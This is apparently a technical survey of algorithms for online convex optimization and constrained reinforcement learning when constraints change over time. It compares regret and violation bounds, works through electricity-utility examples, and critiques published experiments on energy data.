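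After each round, the new algorithm tests a point proposed by the chasing method, which satisfies all constraints so far. The agent accepts the point if the total cost of its accepted points stays below a benchmark. This benchmark is the lowest value that any single permitted decision achieves for total past cost plus a small penalty for distance from the starting point. If the proposal fails the test, the agent moves to the decision that achieves this lowest value and starts a new chase from there.

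The agent learns each constraint only after acting, so in round t it plays z_{t−1}, the point it accepted after the previous round. The point it accepts after round t, z_t, satisfies the new constraint, so the violation in round t is at most G times the distance between z_{t−1} and z_t. The same distance limits the extra cost of playing each point one round late. The sum of these distances therefore controls both total violation and regret, and both are of order √T. If the costs are strongly curved, both fall to order log T. The method takes more computation, because the agent has to find an exact constrained minimum in every round.

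### Rates and lower bounds

The table lists guarantees for arbitrary constraints against a common feasible point, without constants. The violation is always the positive-part total.

| Method | Regret | Violation | Main work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2022 | √T | T^(3/4) | A convex optimization problem |
| Exponential penalty, Sinha and Vaze, 2024 | √T | √T·log T | One gradient step |
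| Projection with one number per decision, Vaze and Sinha, 2025 | √T | Constant | Nearest point of S_t |
| Projection with two numbers, Balasundaram and colleagues, March 2026 | √T | T^(1/3) | Nearest point of S_t |
| Projection in any dimension, Sarkar and Sinha, 2026 | √T | √T | Nearest point of S_t |
| Chasing with a delay, Sarkar and Chakrabartty, September 2026 | √T | √T | Exact constrained minimum |

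An agent can also accept more regret to reduce violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) achieves regret of order T^β and violation of order T^(1−β) over T rounds, for any β between ½ and 1 and a fixed number of dimensions d. With β = ¾ and 10,000 rounds, regret is on the order of 1,000 and violation on the order of 10. But the general version needs about T^d operations per round, or 100 million for 10,000 rounds in two dimensions. A faster version works if the functions are smooth.

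In March, Balasundaram and colleagues proved the T^(1/3) bound and conjectured that the projection algorithm's violation is constant in two dimensions. They disproved the conjecture in July by constructing problems on which the algorithm's violation is at least of order T^((d−1)/(2d)), where d is how many numbers make up each decision. The exponent is 1/4 for d = 2, 1/3 for d = 3 and 0.45 for d = 10.

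In the construction, the points that new constraints cut off lie on circles or spheres that shrink from layer to layer. In two dimensions with 10,000 rounds, there are about 100 circles with ten points each, and the cost functions give the agent about ten rounds to move from one point to the next. The algorithm's worst case in two dimensions is now known to lie between T^(1/4) and T^(1/3).

This lower bound applies only to the projection algorithm. The best lower bounds that Balasundaram and colleagues list for all algorithms are of order √T for regret and √d for violation, where T is the number of rounds and d is the dimension of a decision. The violation bound does not grow with T, so another algorithm might keep violation constant as T grows while regret stays at order √T. Sinha and Vaze wrote in 2024 that their upper bound on violation matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor,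 but the two are close only if d is about as large as T.

### Old constraints never expire

All the methods in the table require a common feasible point, meaning one decision that satisfies the constraints in every round, so they are poorly suited to changing demand. After one hour with a demand of 190 megawatt-hours, the projection algorithm never again commits less than 190. If supply must be within 5 megawatt-hours of demand, and demand is 40 in one hour and 60 in the next, no supply level satisfies both constraints. S_t is then empty, and the algorithm cannot choose its next decision.

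The exponential penalty does not rely on a set that could become empty, but its weight never falls, and its proof assumes that the comparator complies in every round. A utility could drop constraints that are more than a month old. The sets would then no longer be nested, so an agent could breach the same constraint repeatedly, and the proofs above would no longer bound the total violation.

### Following constraints that move

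Wang, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning*, let old constraints lose their influence. Their comparator is the best permitted decision in each separate round, so every round needs an acceptable decision but the rounds don't need one in common. The penalty weight, or queue, follows the rule

Q_t = max{(1 − 1/T)·Q_{t−1} + [g_t(x_t)]_+, εT}.

Before each round, the agent chooses the decision that minimizes the sum of three terms: the cost estimated from last round's slope, a penalty for moving far, and a weight times the breach of last round's constraint. The weight shrinks slightly each round, grows by the size of any breach and can't fall below εT, where ε is a small constant. If no breach exceeds G, the weight also can't rise above GT. With T = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and G = 1, it stays between 5,000 and 10,000.

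With a weight of order T on last round's constraint, the agent rarely breaches it. The penalties over the whole run add up to at most order T, since that is the most the agent could reduce its losses and movement by incurring them. Dividing by the smallest weight, εT, bounds the total breach of last round's constraints by a constant. A decision that satisfies last round's constraint can breach the new one only by as much as the constraint has changed. The total positive-part violation is therefore at most a constant plus the total change V_g. Wang and colleagues prove this rate with a different argument, along with regret of order √(T·V_x), where V_x is the comparator's path length. An extended version does not require knowledge of V_x.

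This improves on the result by Liu, Wu and colleagues for moving comparators, which limits only net violation. If demand rises by 0.02 megawatt-hours every hour, a utility that always commits what the previous hour needed will be short by a total of 200 megawatt-hours after 10,000 hours, which equals V_g. The theorem provides no guarantee if V_g grows in proportion to T.

In one experiment, the algorithm had more than 40% less violation than the one by Guo and colleagues, with no tradeoff. However, the constraints were redrawn at random in every round, so their total change was proportional to T, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee in that case.

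Whether a utility should stay prepared for past peaks in demand depends on how often they return. Suppose demand is usually 150 megawatts but reaches 190 in 100 separate hours out of 10,000. A method that follows demand back down after each peak is short by 40 megawatts every time, for a total of 4,000 megawatt-hours. The projection method is short by 40 megawatts only once, but after that it spends $1,650 more than the first method in almost every hour. It therefore spends up to about $16 million more to avoid 3,960 megawatt-hours of shortage, or about $4,000 per megawatt-hour.

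A forecast that predicted the peaks could avoid both losses. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024) gives bounds on regret and violation that shrink as the prediction errors get smaller. In *Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization*, Supantha and Sinha (2026) extend the exact-feedback theory to any moving comparator, not only the best decision in each round.

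The most recent work combines both ideas. In November, Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, added predictions that may be wrong and let costs and constraints depend on the last few decisions as well as the current one. Their agent runs several copies of a gradient method, each tuned to a different guess of the comparator's path length, and mixes the copies' decisions according to their past performance. Eight copies are enough for 10,000 rounds if any two possible decisions are at most 1 apart.

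With perfect predictions, regret stays below a constant. The violation bound is of order √T, or log T if the agent knows the path length or can observe it during the run. The comparator may move but must satisfy every round's constraint.

Memory makes the problem harder because the agent learns the full effect of a decision only after m more rounds, where m is the length of the memory. Abdullah and colleagues treat this as delayed feedback, which multiplies their basic regret bound by (m + 1)^(3/2). With hourly rounds and a 24-hour memory, the factor is 125. A battery's charge can depend on decisions from much further back, so a fixed memory only approximates it.

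### Noisy constraint values

Everything so far assumes that the agent can measure its breaches exactly. Suppose instead that supply matches demand every hour, but the meter reads 1 unit too high or too low with equal chance. If the agent adds up only the positive readings, they contribute ½ unit per hour on average, so after 10,000 hours it has counted about 5,000 units of shortage that never happened. If it adds up all the readings with their signs, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 100.

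No correction solves the problem in general. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* compares two cases that look identical to the agent. In the first, a fixed constraint allows decisions up to ½, and the readings are off by ½ in either direction. In the second, the readings are exact, and the limit jumps between 0 and 1. Larger decisions bring more reward, so staying near 0 causes regret in the first case, while anything higher breaches the limit about half the time in the second. Over 10,000 rounds, either the expected regret in the first case or the expected positive-part violation in the second is at least about 1,670.

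The paper's algorithm, LEDGER, can still control budget violation. It keeps a running balance of the noisy readings and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, as the basic method does with its price. The penalty weight grows exponentially with the balance. LEDGER also limits how much any single reading can count, so one large error cannot distort the balance.

Expected regret, measured against a fixed decision that satisfies every round's constraint, is of order √T, and expected budget violation is of order √(T·log T). No algorithm can remove the logarithm without giving up the regret guarantee, because the agent must be extra cautious to allow for a constant error in its estimate of the limit. For 10,000 hours, √(T·log T) is about 300, ignoring constants. A battery of that capacity would cover every shortage on an average run if it started full and had no losses, but a longer run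 would need a larger battery.

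## Reinforcement learning when constraints change between episodes

A utility that commits supply hour by hour can calculate afterwards how any other commitment would have turned out. This is harder with a battery, because the charge left after one hour carries over to the next. The utility has to learn the *dynamics*, meaning how its actions change the state, and it collects data only on the states it visits. If it never lets the battery run low in winter, it does not learn what happens when the battery is low in winter.

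Old data are misleading once the dynamics have changed, and recent data are scarce for states the agent rarely visits. Suppose a battery that was half full at noon used to last through the evening on 95% of days, but it has aged and now does so on only 60%. An estimate of this percentage from all past data would be too high. But if the battery is half full at noon on one day in ten, the last 100 days contain only ten useful observations, and an estimate from those is typically off by about 15 percentage points.

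### Ding and Lavaei's algorithm

Ding and Lavaei let the rewards, the constrained score and the dynamics all change, and their agent handles this by starting over at regular intervals. In each episode, it updates its policy, adjusts its penalty for violations and estimates how well the policy performs.

The agent keeps a probability for every action in every state. To update the policy, it multiplies each probability by exp(α(Q_r + μQ_g)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here α is the step size, Q_r and Q_g are the reward and the constrained score expected from that action until the end of the episode, and μ is the weight on Q_g. If α is 0.1 and two actions start out equally likely, but Q_r + μQ_g is higher by 1 for one of them for 100 episodes, the agent comes to favor that action by e^10 to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. If the other action then becomes better by 1, the agent needs another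 100 episodes to return to even odds. To avoid this delay, it resets all actions to equal probabilities every L episodes.

It also discards its old data every W episodes. For a run of 10,000 episodes with five states, five actions, a strict feasibility margin and a variation budget of 1, the formulas give an L of about 460 and a W of about 2,300, ignoring constants. If the budget is 8, both intervals are a quarter as long.

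Resetting the policy reduces safety for one episode, because the agent picks every action equally often, including those it has found to be unsafe. The penalty weight on constraint violations carries over, as do the estimates unless they are also due for a reset, so the agent starts to move away from unsafe actions in the next episode.

The agent makes optimistic estimates by adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, so it overestimates both the reward and the constrained score. It tries unfamiliar actions early, whereas pessimistic methods wait until an action looks safe even in a bad case. The agent therefore doesn't need a known safe policy, but it will violate the constraint while it learns.

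The price follows the basic dual update with two changes:

μ ← μ + η(b − V_g − ξμ), kept between 0 and χ.

Here b is the episode's threshold and V_g is the estimated score. The term ξμ, called *regularization*, lowers μ slightly in every episode, and χ is a cap on μ. Ding and Lavaei use either regularization or the cap, depending on what the agent knows about the constraint.

### A margin or a forecast

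In every episode, some policy must beat the constraint threshold by at least γ, and the agent must know γ to set the cap on the penalty weight. The weight that makes the best policy comply is then at most H/γ, where H is the number of steps per episode, and Ding and Lavaei set the cap at twice that. With 24 steps, the cap is 48 for a margin of 1 and 480 for a margin of 0.1, and the guarantees are ten times weaker with the smaller margin.

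Regularization is for cases where some policy satisfies the constraint in each episode, but possibly with no margin. The constraint's Lagrange multiplier may then have no natural upper limit, and regularization keeps it stable by pulling it toward zero. If the score stays below the threshold by v, the multiplier levels off at v/ξ, where ξ is the regularization strength. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and the agent complies only once the multiplier reaches 5. Holding it there requires a lasting shortfall of 0.05 per episode, so stabilizing the multiplier this way means tolerating a small violation.

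A large multiplier on the constraint also magnifies errors in the estimated score. The agent therefore needs a bound on how much the score and the dynamics can change between restarts, and it adds to its estimate the largest error these changes could cause. When there are few enough states to list, the amount added is the change in the score plus H times the change in the dynamics, where H is the number of steps in an episode. For example, if H is 24, the score changes by 0.2 and the dynamics change by 0.01, the agent adds 0.44.

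Ding and Lavaei consider this assumption suitable for energy systems and supply chains, where a demand forecast is usually available. But the theorem requires an upper limit on change, and an ordinary forecast gives only a best guess of demand. The theorem also requires an upper limit on change in the dynamics, which a demand forecast does not provide if, for example, the battery is aging.

### How fast the bounds grow

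Ding and Lavaei bound net violation. Their total variation budget also includes changes in the best policy from one episode to the next. The agent needs this budget in advance, which is a strong requirement because the best policy is unknown.

If there are few enough states to list and a margin exists, regret and violation are both of order M^(2/3)·B^(1/3). Ding and Lavaei also cover *linear kernel* problems, in which the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions with unknown weights. These problems can have infinitely many states. For them, both bounds grow like M^(3/4), with or without a margin.

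When the states can be listed but there is no margin, the user can accept more regret for less violation by increasing a parameter a between 1/3 and 1/2. Regret is of order M^((1+a)/2) and violation of order M^(1−a/2), again times B^(1/3). The exponents of M are 2/3 for regret and 5/6 for violation at a = 1/3, and both are 3/4 at a = 1/2.

The tradeoff comes from the regularization. Let V be the net violation. The proof shows that for every μ ≥ 0,

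μV − cμ² ≤ D, where c = ξM/2 + 1/(2η).

D grows at least in proportion to M, because the proof allows for the agent to earn up to H more than the comparator in every episode. The left side is largest at μ = V/(2c), where it equals V²/(4c), so V ≤ 2√(cD). If ξ is of order M^(−a), then c is of order M^(1−a) and V is at most of order M^(1−a/2). A weaker pull therefore means less violation. But the proof requires ξ to be at least about αH², so a weaker pull also means smaller policy steps, which slow the agent's learning and increase its regret.

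The table shows how long the bounds take to become informative, meaning lower than the worst possible total, in a problem with five states, five actions, five steps and a variation budget of 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Assumption | Regret bound informative after | Violation bound informative after |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1 | 175,000 episodes | 175,000 episodes |
| No margin, a = 1/3 | 3,100 episodes | 9.8 million episodes |
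| No margin, a = 1/2 | 46,000 episodes | 46,000 episodes |

If each episode lasts a day, 46,000 episodes take about 125 years. The bounds with a margin grow more slowly but start higher, because they depend more strongly on the number of steps.

Regular cycles are a problem here too. If demand goes through the same changes every year, B grows in proportion to M, and so does M^(2/3)·B^(1/3). The theorem then no longer implies that the average violation tends to zero.

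### Zero net violation and an unknown budget

*Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) improved on this. Its agent has no net violation in expectation if the run is long enough, and one version does not need to know the variation budget. Both versions require a margin in every episode.

Their basic algorithm also restarts, after each frame of M^0.6/B^(2/3) episodes, which is about 250 when M is 10,000 and B is 1. Within a frame, the agent estimates the value of each action without a model of the dynamics and takes the action with the best combination of reward and priced score. At the end of the frame, it adjusts the price and discards its estimates.

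To eliminate the violation, the agent aims for a slightly stricter threshold, b + ε. If its scores fall short of this threshold by a total of E, they fall short of the original one by only E − Mε. Wei and colleagues choose ε of order M^(−1/5), so the total slack Mε is of order M^(4/5), and prove that E is smaller than Mε once M is large enough. The slack reduces reward, and regret is also of order M^(4/5).

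The proof requires a very large number of episodes because ε must be at most half the margin. With five states, five actions, five steps, a margin of 1 and a budget of 1, meeting this condition takes 10^20 episodes, even ignoring the logarithmic factors.

The result suits slow drift better than sudden change, because the proof also assumes that the changes are spread fairly evenly over the frames. If the environment jumps by 1 within a single frame, the assumption holds only for a budget of at least M^1.2, and a budget that large makes the regret bound useless.

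Individual episodes may still breach the constraint, because the slack only has to cover the total violation across episodes. Suppose the utility has to score 23 a day and aims for 23.1. If its expected scores alternate between 22.4 and 23.8, they average 23.1 and the net violation is zero. But the utility misses the threshold by 0.6 every other day, so its positive-part violation after 10,000 days is 3,000. Wei and colleagues also take the expectation over all possible runs, so a run with a net surplus can offset one with a net shortage.

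When the budget B is unknown, the agent restarts on two levels. It divides the run of M episodes into longer stretches of M^(5/9) episodes each, or about 170 episodes when M is 10,000. At the start of each stretch, it picks a guess for B and runs a fresh copy of the basic algorithm with it. Exp3, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, then makes successful guesses more likely to be picked again.

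Wei and colleagues had to decide what counts as success. If only reward counted, the agent would favor guesses that led it to breach the constraint. If every guess that led to a breach scored zero, the agent could not tell a near miss from a disaster. They therefore divide the stretch's total constrained score by M^(1/9), and add the reward only if the total score reaches the threshold. Here are three guesses in a run of 10,000 days, with stretches of 167 days and a threshold of 3,841 (23 a day):

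| Guess | Reward | Constrained score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 3,900 | 2,000 + 3,900/2.78 = 3,400 |
| B | 2,500 | 3,800 | 3,800/2.78 = 1,370 |
| C | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,000/2.78 = 1,080 |

Guess A gets the most credit despite its lower reward, and B, which only just missed the threshold, gets more than C. When the budget is unknown, the regret bound rises from order M^(4/5) to order M^(8/9). For 10,000 episodes, that is an increase from about 1,600 to about 3,600, ignoring constants.

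In a simulated grid world that changed over time, the basic algorithm soon satisfied the constraint and two older algorithms did not. The comparison was easy because one of the older algorithms ignored constraints and the other was designed for settings where nothing changes.

### Why agents swing between safe and unsafe policies

Agents that put a price on violations tend to alternate between violating the constraint and exceeding it by more than necessary. Suppose the utility has a cautious policy that scores 24 and a cheap one that scores 22 but saves $1,000 a day, and the threshold is 23. The cheap policy is better if the price per missing point is below $500, and the cautious one is better if it is above $500. The agent should use each policy half the time, which meets the threshold exactly, but at $500 every mixture is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose an even split.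 Instead, the price rises and falls around $500, and the agent switches between the two policies.

Efroni and colleagues' method of solving a linear program in every episode avoids this problem. They left open whether methods based on Lagrange multipliers, which need less computation, could also keep positive-part violation sublinear.

In 2023, Müller and colleagues gave a partial answer with a method called the *augmented Lagrangian*. In each episode, the agent picks the policy that minimizes

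cost + [λ + η·v]_+²/(2η),

where v is the policy's violation, negative if there is slack. It then raises or lowers the price λ by η·v. The square makes a mixture strictly better than either extreme. With η = 100 and a price of $450, the utility's best choice is the cheap policy on 75% of days, for a violation of 0.5. The price then rises by 50 to $500. At that price the best choice is an even mixture with no violation, so the price stays there. If the price starts at zero, the utility has a violation of 1 in each of the first five episodes and none after that.

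This calculation assumes that the agent knows the dynamics. Müller and colleagues' agent first repeats a known safe policy until it has learned them well enough. Ignoring constants, this takes roughly 300,000 episodes in a problem with five states, five actions, five steps and a margin of 1. After that, regret and positive-part violation are of order √M.

The 2024 algorithm by Müller and colleagues needs a safe policy to exist but does not need to know it. It adds a reward for randomness (*entropy*) to the agent's objective, along with a pull on the price like Ding and Lavaei's. If the utility gets $100 per unit of entropy, it uses the cheap policy on 73% of days at a price of $450, 50% at $500 and 27% at $550. Small changes in price cause only moderate changes in policy, and the swings die out. But the entropy reward also draws the agent away from the best policy, so it has to be small,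 which means it steadies the agent slowly. The resulting bounds are of order M^0.93.

Zuo and colleagues get their near-constant positive-part violation by combining the two regularizers with a safety margin. This margin has to cover the error in each separate episode, whereas Wei and colleagues' slack only had to exceed the total error over the whole run. The error in episode t is at most of order t^(−1/6), so they let the margin shrink at the same rate, with a large enough constant. The margins add up to order M^(5/6), which is the source of the regret. When Zuo and colleagues removed the regularizers in an experiment, the swings came back, so the margin was not enough by itself.

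All three algorithms assume that the average constraint and the dynamics stay fixed. A shrinking margin is particularly unsuitable if these change, because by episode 10,000 the margin is only about a fifth of its original size, ignoring logarithmic factors. A change in the constraint larger than the remaining margin would cause breaches that the proof does not allow for.

### Positive-part violation under arbitrary constraints

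Zhu and colleagues let the constraint costs change arbitrarily and still bound both regret and positive-part violation by order √M, up to logarithmic factors and without a margin.

They describe each policy by its *occupancy measure*, which lists the probability of each combination of step, state and action. If the battery is half full at noon on 40% of days and the policy then charges it half the time, this combination has a probability of 0.2. The expected cost of an episode is the sum of each combination's probability times its cost. This turns the task into online convex optimization, where Sinha and Vaze's exponential penalty works.

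The remaining difficulty is that the agent does not know the dynamics, so it can't be sure which occupancy measures are possible. It considers every occupancy measure that would be possible under some dynamics consistent with its data. With high probability, the true dynamics are among those consistent with the data, so the agent never rules out the comparator. As data accumulate, the range of plausible dynamics narrows.

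The agent also predicts that the next episode's slope will match the last one's, and its regret is lower when these predictions are accurate. If it had a perfect simulator and the reward were fixed, its regret would stay below a constant.

In the problem with five states, five actions and five steps, the violation bound falls below the worst possible total after about 5,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ding and Lavaei's bounds need many more episodes, but this bound depends on three conditions that theirs do not.

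The comparator is a single policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode, so one extreme episode can make it very cautious in all of them. Ding and Lavaei's comparator can include a different policy for that one episode.

The dynamics must stay fixed, and rewards may vary only at random around a fixed average. Demand may change arbitrarily if it affects only the cost of a shortage in the utility's model. But if the model includes demand in the state, a new demand pattern changes the dynamics and the theorem no longer applies.

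Finally, the agent must learn the whole cost function after each episode, including the costs of actions it did not take. This is realistic if the constraint depends only on demand, because the utility can calculate the shortage for any battery level once it knows the day's demand. It is unrealistic if the constraint depends on the condition of a transformer, which shows only under load.

Zhu and colleagues report sublinear violation in a simulation of 3,000 episodes, but the result is hard to interpret. They describe a cost limit of zero and costs drawn independently in each episode from seven values between −1 and 1 that average zero. Under this setup, practically any policy would exceed the limit in a large share of episodes, so no comparator would exist and violation would have to grow linearly with the number of episodes.

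### Constraints that stray from a fixed average

*Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) requires only bandit feedback and lets the comparator satisfy the constraint on average. As in the bandit results of Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, the bounds include C, the total distance from a fixed average, but C here covers rewards as well as costs. Regret and positive-part violation are both of order √M + C. The dynamics are again fixed.

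If the agent knows C, it widens its confidence intervals to allow for misleading observations. Suppose C is 20 and the agent has tried an action 400 times in 10,000 episodes. If all 20 units of disturbance affected this action, they shifted its average by 20/400 = 0.05. With five states, five actions and a 5% chance of error, the interval widens from 0.14 to about 0.19 in each direction.

The agent uses the low end of the interval as an action's cost, so a wider interval makes more policies look safe. Guessing C too high therefore weakens the violation bound. Stradi and colleagues point out that guessing too low does not, but it can rule out the best policy and increase regret.

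An agent that does not know C runs several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for C (2, 4, 8 and so on). For 10,000 episodes, it runs 14 copies. It follows one copy in each episode and gradually favors those with a higher reward after subtracting a penalty for violations. The penalty must outweigh whatever reward a copy can gain by violating the constraint. With a margin of ρ, this gain is at most H/ρ per unit of violation, so the agent has to know the margin, or at least a lower limit on it, to set the penalty.

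The table compares these bounds with Ding and Lavaei's for two kinds of change over 10,000 episodes, leaving out all other factors and any change in the best policy.

| Change in the average score | B | M^(2/3)·B^(1/3) | C | √M + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from 0 to 1 | 1 | 460 | 2,500 | 2,600 |
| 100 isolated episodes that are off by 1 | 200 | 2,700 | 100 | 200 |

Ding and Lavaei's bound is much lower for the drift, while Stradi and colleagues' bound is much lower for the isolated disturbances. But only the second bound keeps slack in one episode from cancelling a violation in another.

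### Forgetting only when violations build up

The 2026 algorithm by Stradi and colleagues adjusts how quickly it forgets old observations based on its total constraint violation, not on a fixed schedule. As long as the violation is no larger than random variation could explain, the agent averages all its past observations of an action's cost, so after 400 observations the newest has a weight of 1/400. If the violation is larger, the agent gives new observations more weight. At a weight of 1/10, the estimate would depend mostly on the last ten or twenty observations.

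The algorithm works for both random and arbitrary constraints. If the constraints vary at random around a fixed average, regret and positive-part violation are of order √M, with no margin. If they change arbitrarily, the paper bounds only net violation, also at order √M and without a margin, and the reward guarantee covers only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of what the best unconstrained policy could earn.

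But the agent may take far too long to notice a change. It starts forgetting old data faster only when its total violation reaches a threshold. With five states, five actions, five steps per episode and a 5% chance of error, the paper's formula sets that threshold at roughly 10,000 times the square root of the number of episodes so far. An agent that breached the constraint as badly as possible at every step would need about four million episodes to reach it. Until then, it would keep giving old and new data equal weight.

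### The guarantees compared

The table lists the main results for problems with finitely many states, omitting logarithmic and constant factors. "Visited" means the agent observes rewards and costs only for the state-action pairs it visits. The guarantees for changing dynamics bound only net violation, not positive-part violation.

| Method | Violation measure | What may change | Feedback | Main assumption | Regret | Violation |
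|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei, with margin | Net | Rewards, constraints and dynamics, within a known budget | Visited | Known margin in every episode | M^(2/3)·B^(1/3) | M^(2/3)·B^(1/3) |
| Ding and Lavaei, without margin | Net | Same | Visited | Known limits on change between restarts | M^((1+a)/2)·B^(1/3) | M^(1−a/2)·B^(1/3) |
| Wei and colleagues, known budget | Net, in expectation | Same, spread evenly | Visited | Margin in every episode, very long run | M^(4/5)·B^(1/3) | Zero |
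| Wei and colleagues, unknown budget | Net, in expectation | Same, with an unknown budget | Visited | Margin in every episode, very long run | M^(8/9)·B^(1/3) | Zero |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | Positive-part | Nothing | Visited | Known safe policy with a known margin | √M | √M |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Positive-part | Nothing | Visited | Some policy has a margin | M^0.93 | M^0.93 |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | Positive-part | Nothing, apart from random variation | Visited | Some policy has a margin of known size | M^(5/6) | Near-constant |
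| Zhu and colleagues, 2025 | Positive-part | Constraints, arbitrarily | All costs afterwards, visited rewards | One policy is safe in every episode | √M | √M |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Positive-part | Rewards and constraints, by a total of C | Visited | Known C, or a margin | √M + C | √M + C |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2026, random constraints | Positive-part | Rewards, arbitrarily | Visited | Some policy is safe on average | √M | √M |
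| Stradi and colleagues, 2026, arbitrary constraints | Net | Rewards and constraints, arbitrarily | Visited | Margin, for the reward guarantee only | √M, against a fraction of the best reward | √M |

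## Results on energy data

Many of the bounds for reinforcement learning become informative only after decades of daily episodes, so a utility needs measurements to know how an algorithm behaves in its first year. Liu and colleagues ran two tests on electricity data in their 2026 paper on structured constraints and reported positive-part violation for both. Their agent makes a decision every hour, with no battery or other state linking the hours.

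### Detecting drift, cycles and switches

Their method is called SA-PD, for Structure-Adaptive Primal-Dual. It starts from the basic dual update, which puts a price on breaches. After each round, it also measures how far the constraint function has moved since the round before. For a capacity limit, this is simply the change in the limit. The method then looks for the three patterns that the paper defines:

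- **Drift:** It finds the largest change in the last 100 rounds. If this is large, it lets the price move less per round, to keep it from overshooting.
- **Switches:** If the newest change is more than three times the recent average, it assumes that conditions have switched and resets the price to zero.
- **Cycles:** It compares each limit with the limit p rounds earlier, for many values of p. If the two are nearly equal on average, it assumes a cycle of p rounds. At the start of each new cycle, it moves the price halfway toward its average at the same point in earlier cycles.

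For example, if the penalty is now 2 but averaged 6 at this hour on earlier days, the method raises it to 4. The agent then becomes more careful before the limit tightens.

Resetting the penalty weight to zero makes sense when a limit loosens, because a high weight would keep the agent too cautious. The reset is harder to justify when a limit tightens, because the agent then needs a higher weight. Even so, removing the reset raised violation by 38% in a test on artificial data with 20 temporary drops in the limit. Removing the drift adjustment raised violation by 60% when the limit drifted.

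### Twenty electricity customers

The first test uses the hourly consumption of 20 customers over 10,000 hours, about 14 months. Every hour, the agent allocates each customer between 0 and 1 units of power on a normalized scale. Its loss is the sum of the squared differences between each customer's demand and allocation. The total allocation must not exceed 85% of average total demand over 24 hours.

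The second test uses hourly data from a transformer. The limit on its weighted load is normally 0.7, on a scale where full load is 1, but it drops to 0.3 during eight maintenance windows of 100 hours each. The load data are real, but Liu and colleagues invented the maintenance windows.

They compare SA-PD with two older methods, one that uses the basic dual update with a fixed step size and one based on a virtual queue. The table adds the average violation per hour and the largest number of hours that could have had a breach of 0.1 or more, calculated from the counting rule.

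| Test | Method | Violation | Average per hour | Hours with a breach of 0.1 or more | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | SA-PD | 77.2 | 0.0077 | At most 772 | 7,779 |
| Customers | Fixed step | 163.4 | 0.0163 | At most 1,634 | 7,564 |
| Customers | Virtual queue | 338.0 | 0.0338 | At most 3,380 | 7,449 |
| Transformer | SA-PD | 162.5 | 0.0163 | At most 1,625 | 1,639 |
| Transformer | Fixed step | 178.1 | 0.0178 | At most 1,781 | 1,600 |
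| Transformer | Virtual queue | 190.6 | 0.0191 | At most 1,906 | 1,600 |

In the customer test, SA-PD had 53% less violation than the fixed-step method and 77% less than the virtual queue. Its loss was 3% and 4% higher, respectively. This trade may be worse than it looks, because a violation in this test means that the agent allocated too much power, and unmet demand appears only in the loss.

If the agent always obeyed the limit, customers would go without at least 15% of the power they wanted, apart from small effects at the start and end of the run. An agent that allocated nothing would have no violation. The result therefore shows how well the agent respected a capacity limit, but gives little information about whether supply and demand balanced.

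Averaging over 24 hours removes daily cycles, although Liu and colleagues present this as a test of a daily cycle. If demand alternates between 100 and 200 every twelve hours, the 24-hour average is always 150 and the limit never changes. The average still reflects slower changes, such as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Liu and colleagues' report that the method detected a 24-hour cycle within 72 hours is weak evidence for a cycle, because a slowly changing limit looks almost the same after any short interval.

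They report that the step size for the price fell to 0.003 at times of peak demand, which also does not fit their formula. With their margin of 0.12, the formula gives a step that small only if the limit moves by 20 units in an hour, which is the most that all 20 customers together could receive. Someone should rerun the test before a utility relies on it.

### Maintenance windows

The improvement in the transformer test was much smaller, at 9% over the fixed-step method and 15% over the virtual queue. The average violation of 0.016 per hour probably understates how severe the breaches were, because Liu and colleagues report that the total violation rises in steps at the maintenance windows. If all of it occurred in those 800 hours, the average breach there was 0.2, so the load was about two thirds above the reduced limit of 0.3.

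A very simple rule, always keeping the load within the previous hour's limit, would have kept the total violation to at most 3.2, about a fiftieth of SA-PD's. Once a window begins, the limit stays the same for 100 hours, and the agent sees it after the first hour. An agent following the rule would therefore breach the constraint only in the first hour of each window, by at most 0.4. Its loss would probably be higher than SA-PD's, because it would have to cut the load further during maintenance.

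Liu and colleagues did not test such a rule, or the method by Wang and colleagues that puts a heavy weight on the last round's constraint. As Wang and colleagues note in their survey of earlier results, both of the baselines Liu and colleagues used come from work on net violation, so it is not surprising that these baselines did poorly on positive-part violation.

The detection results also contain a discrepancy. Liu and colleagues report that the method detected eight switches, one per maintenance window, with no false alarms. But the limit changes twice per window, when it drops and when it returns to normal, so by their own rule the method should have detected 16 switches.

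### What an operator would still need

The totals don't distinguish many small breaches from a few large ones. The 77.2 units in the customer test could be 772 breaches of 0.1 or ten of 7.72. To judge the risk, an operator would need the size of the largest breach in megawatts and the longest run of consecutive breaches. They would also need a separate figure for unmet demand, because the loss combines it with power that customers did not want.

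For the transformer, the operator would also need to know how hot it got. The dataset includes temperatures, but the constraint covers only the load, and the temperatures are historical records that do not respond to the agent's decisions. Demand in both tests is also recorded, so a replay cannot show how customers would react to shortages. The model has no storage or grid frequency, so a bad decision in one hour has no physical effect on the next.

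The theorems for SA-PD do not fill these gaps. For a drifting constraint, the main text gives a regret bound with one term of order √T and another that grows with the drift. The proof in the appendix also contains a term of order T^(3/4) that the stated bound omits. In the proof, the drift term is divided by the cube of the margin, while in the stated bound it is divided by the margin itself. This makes the proof's drift term about 70 times as large when the margin is 0.12.

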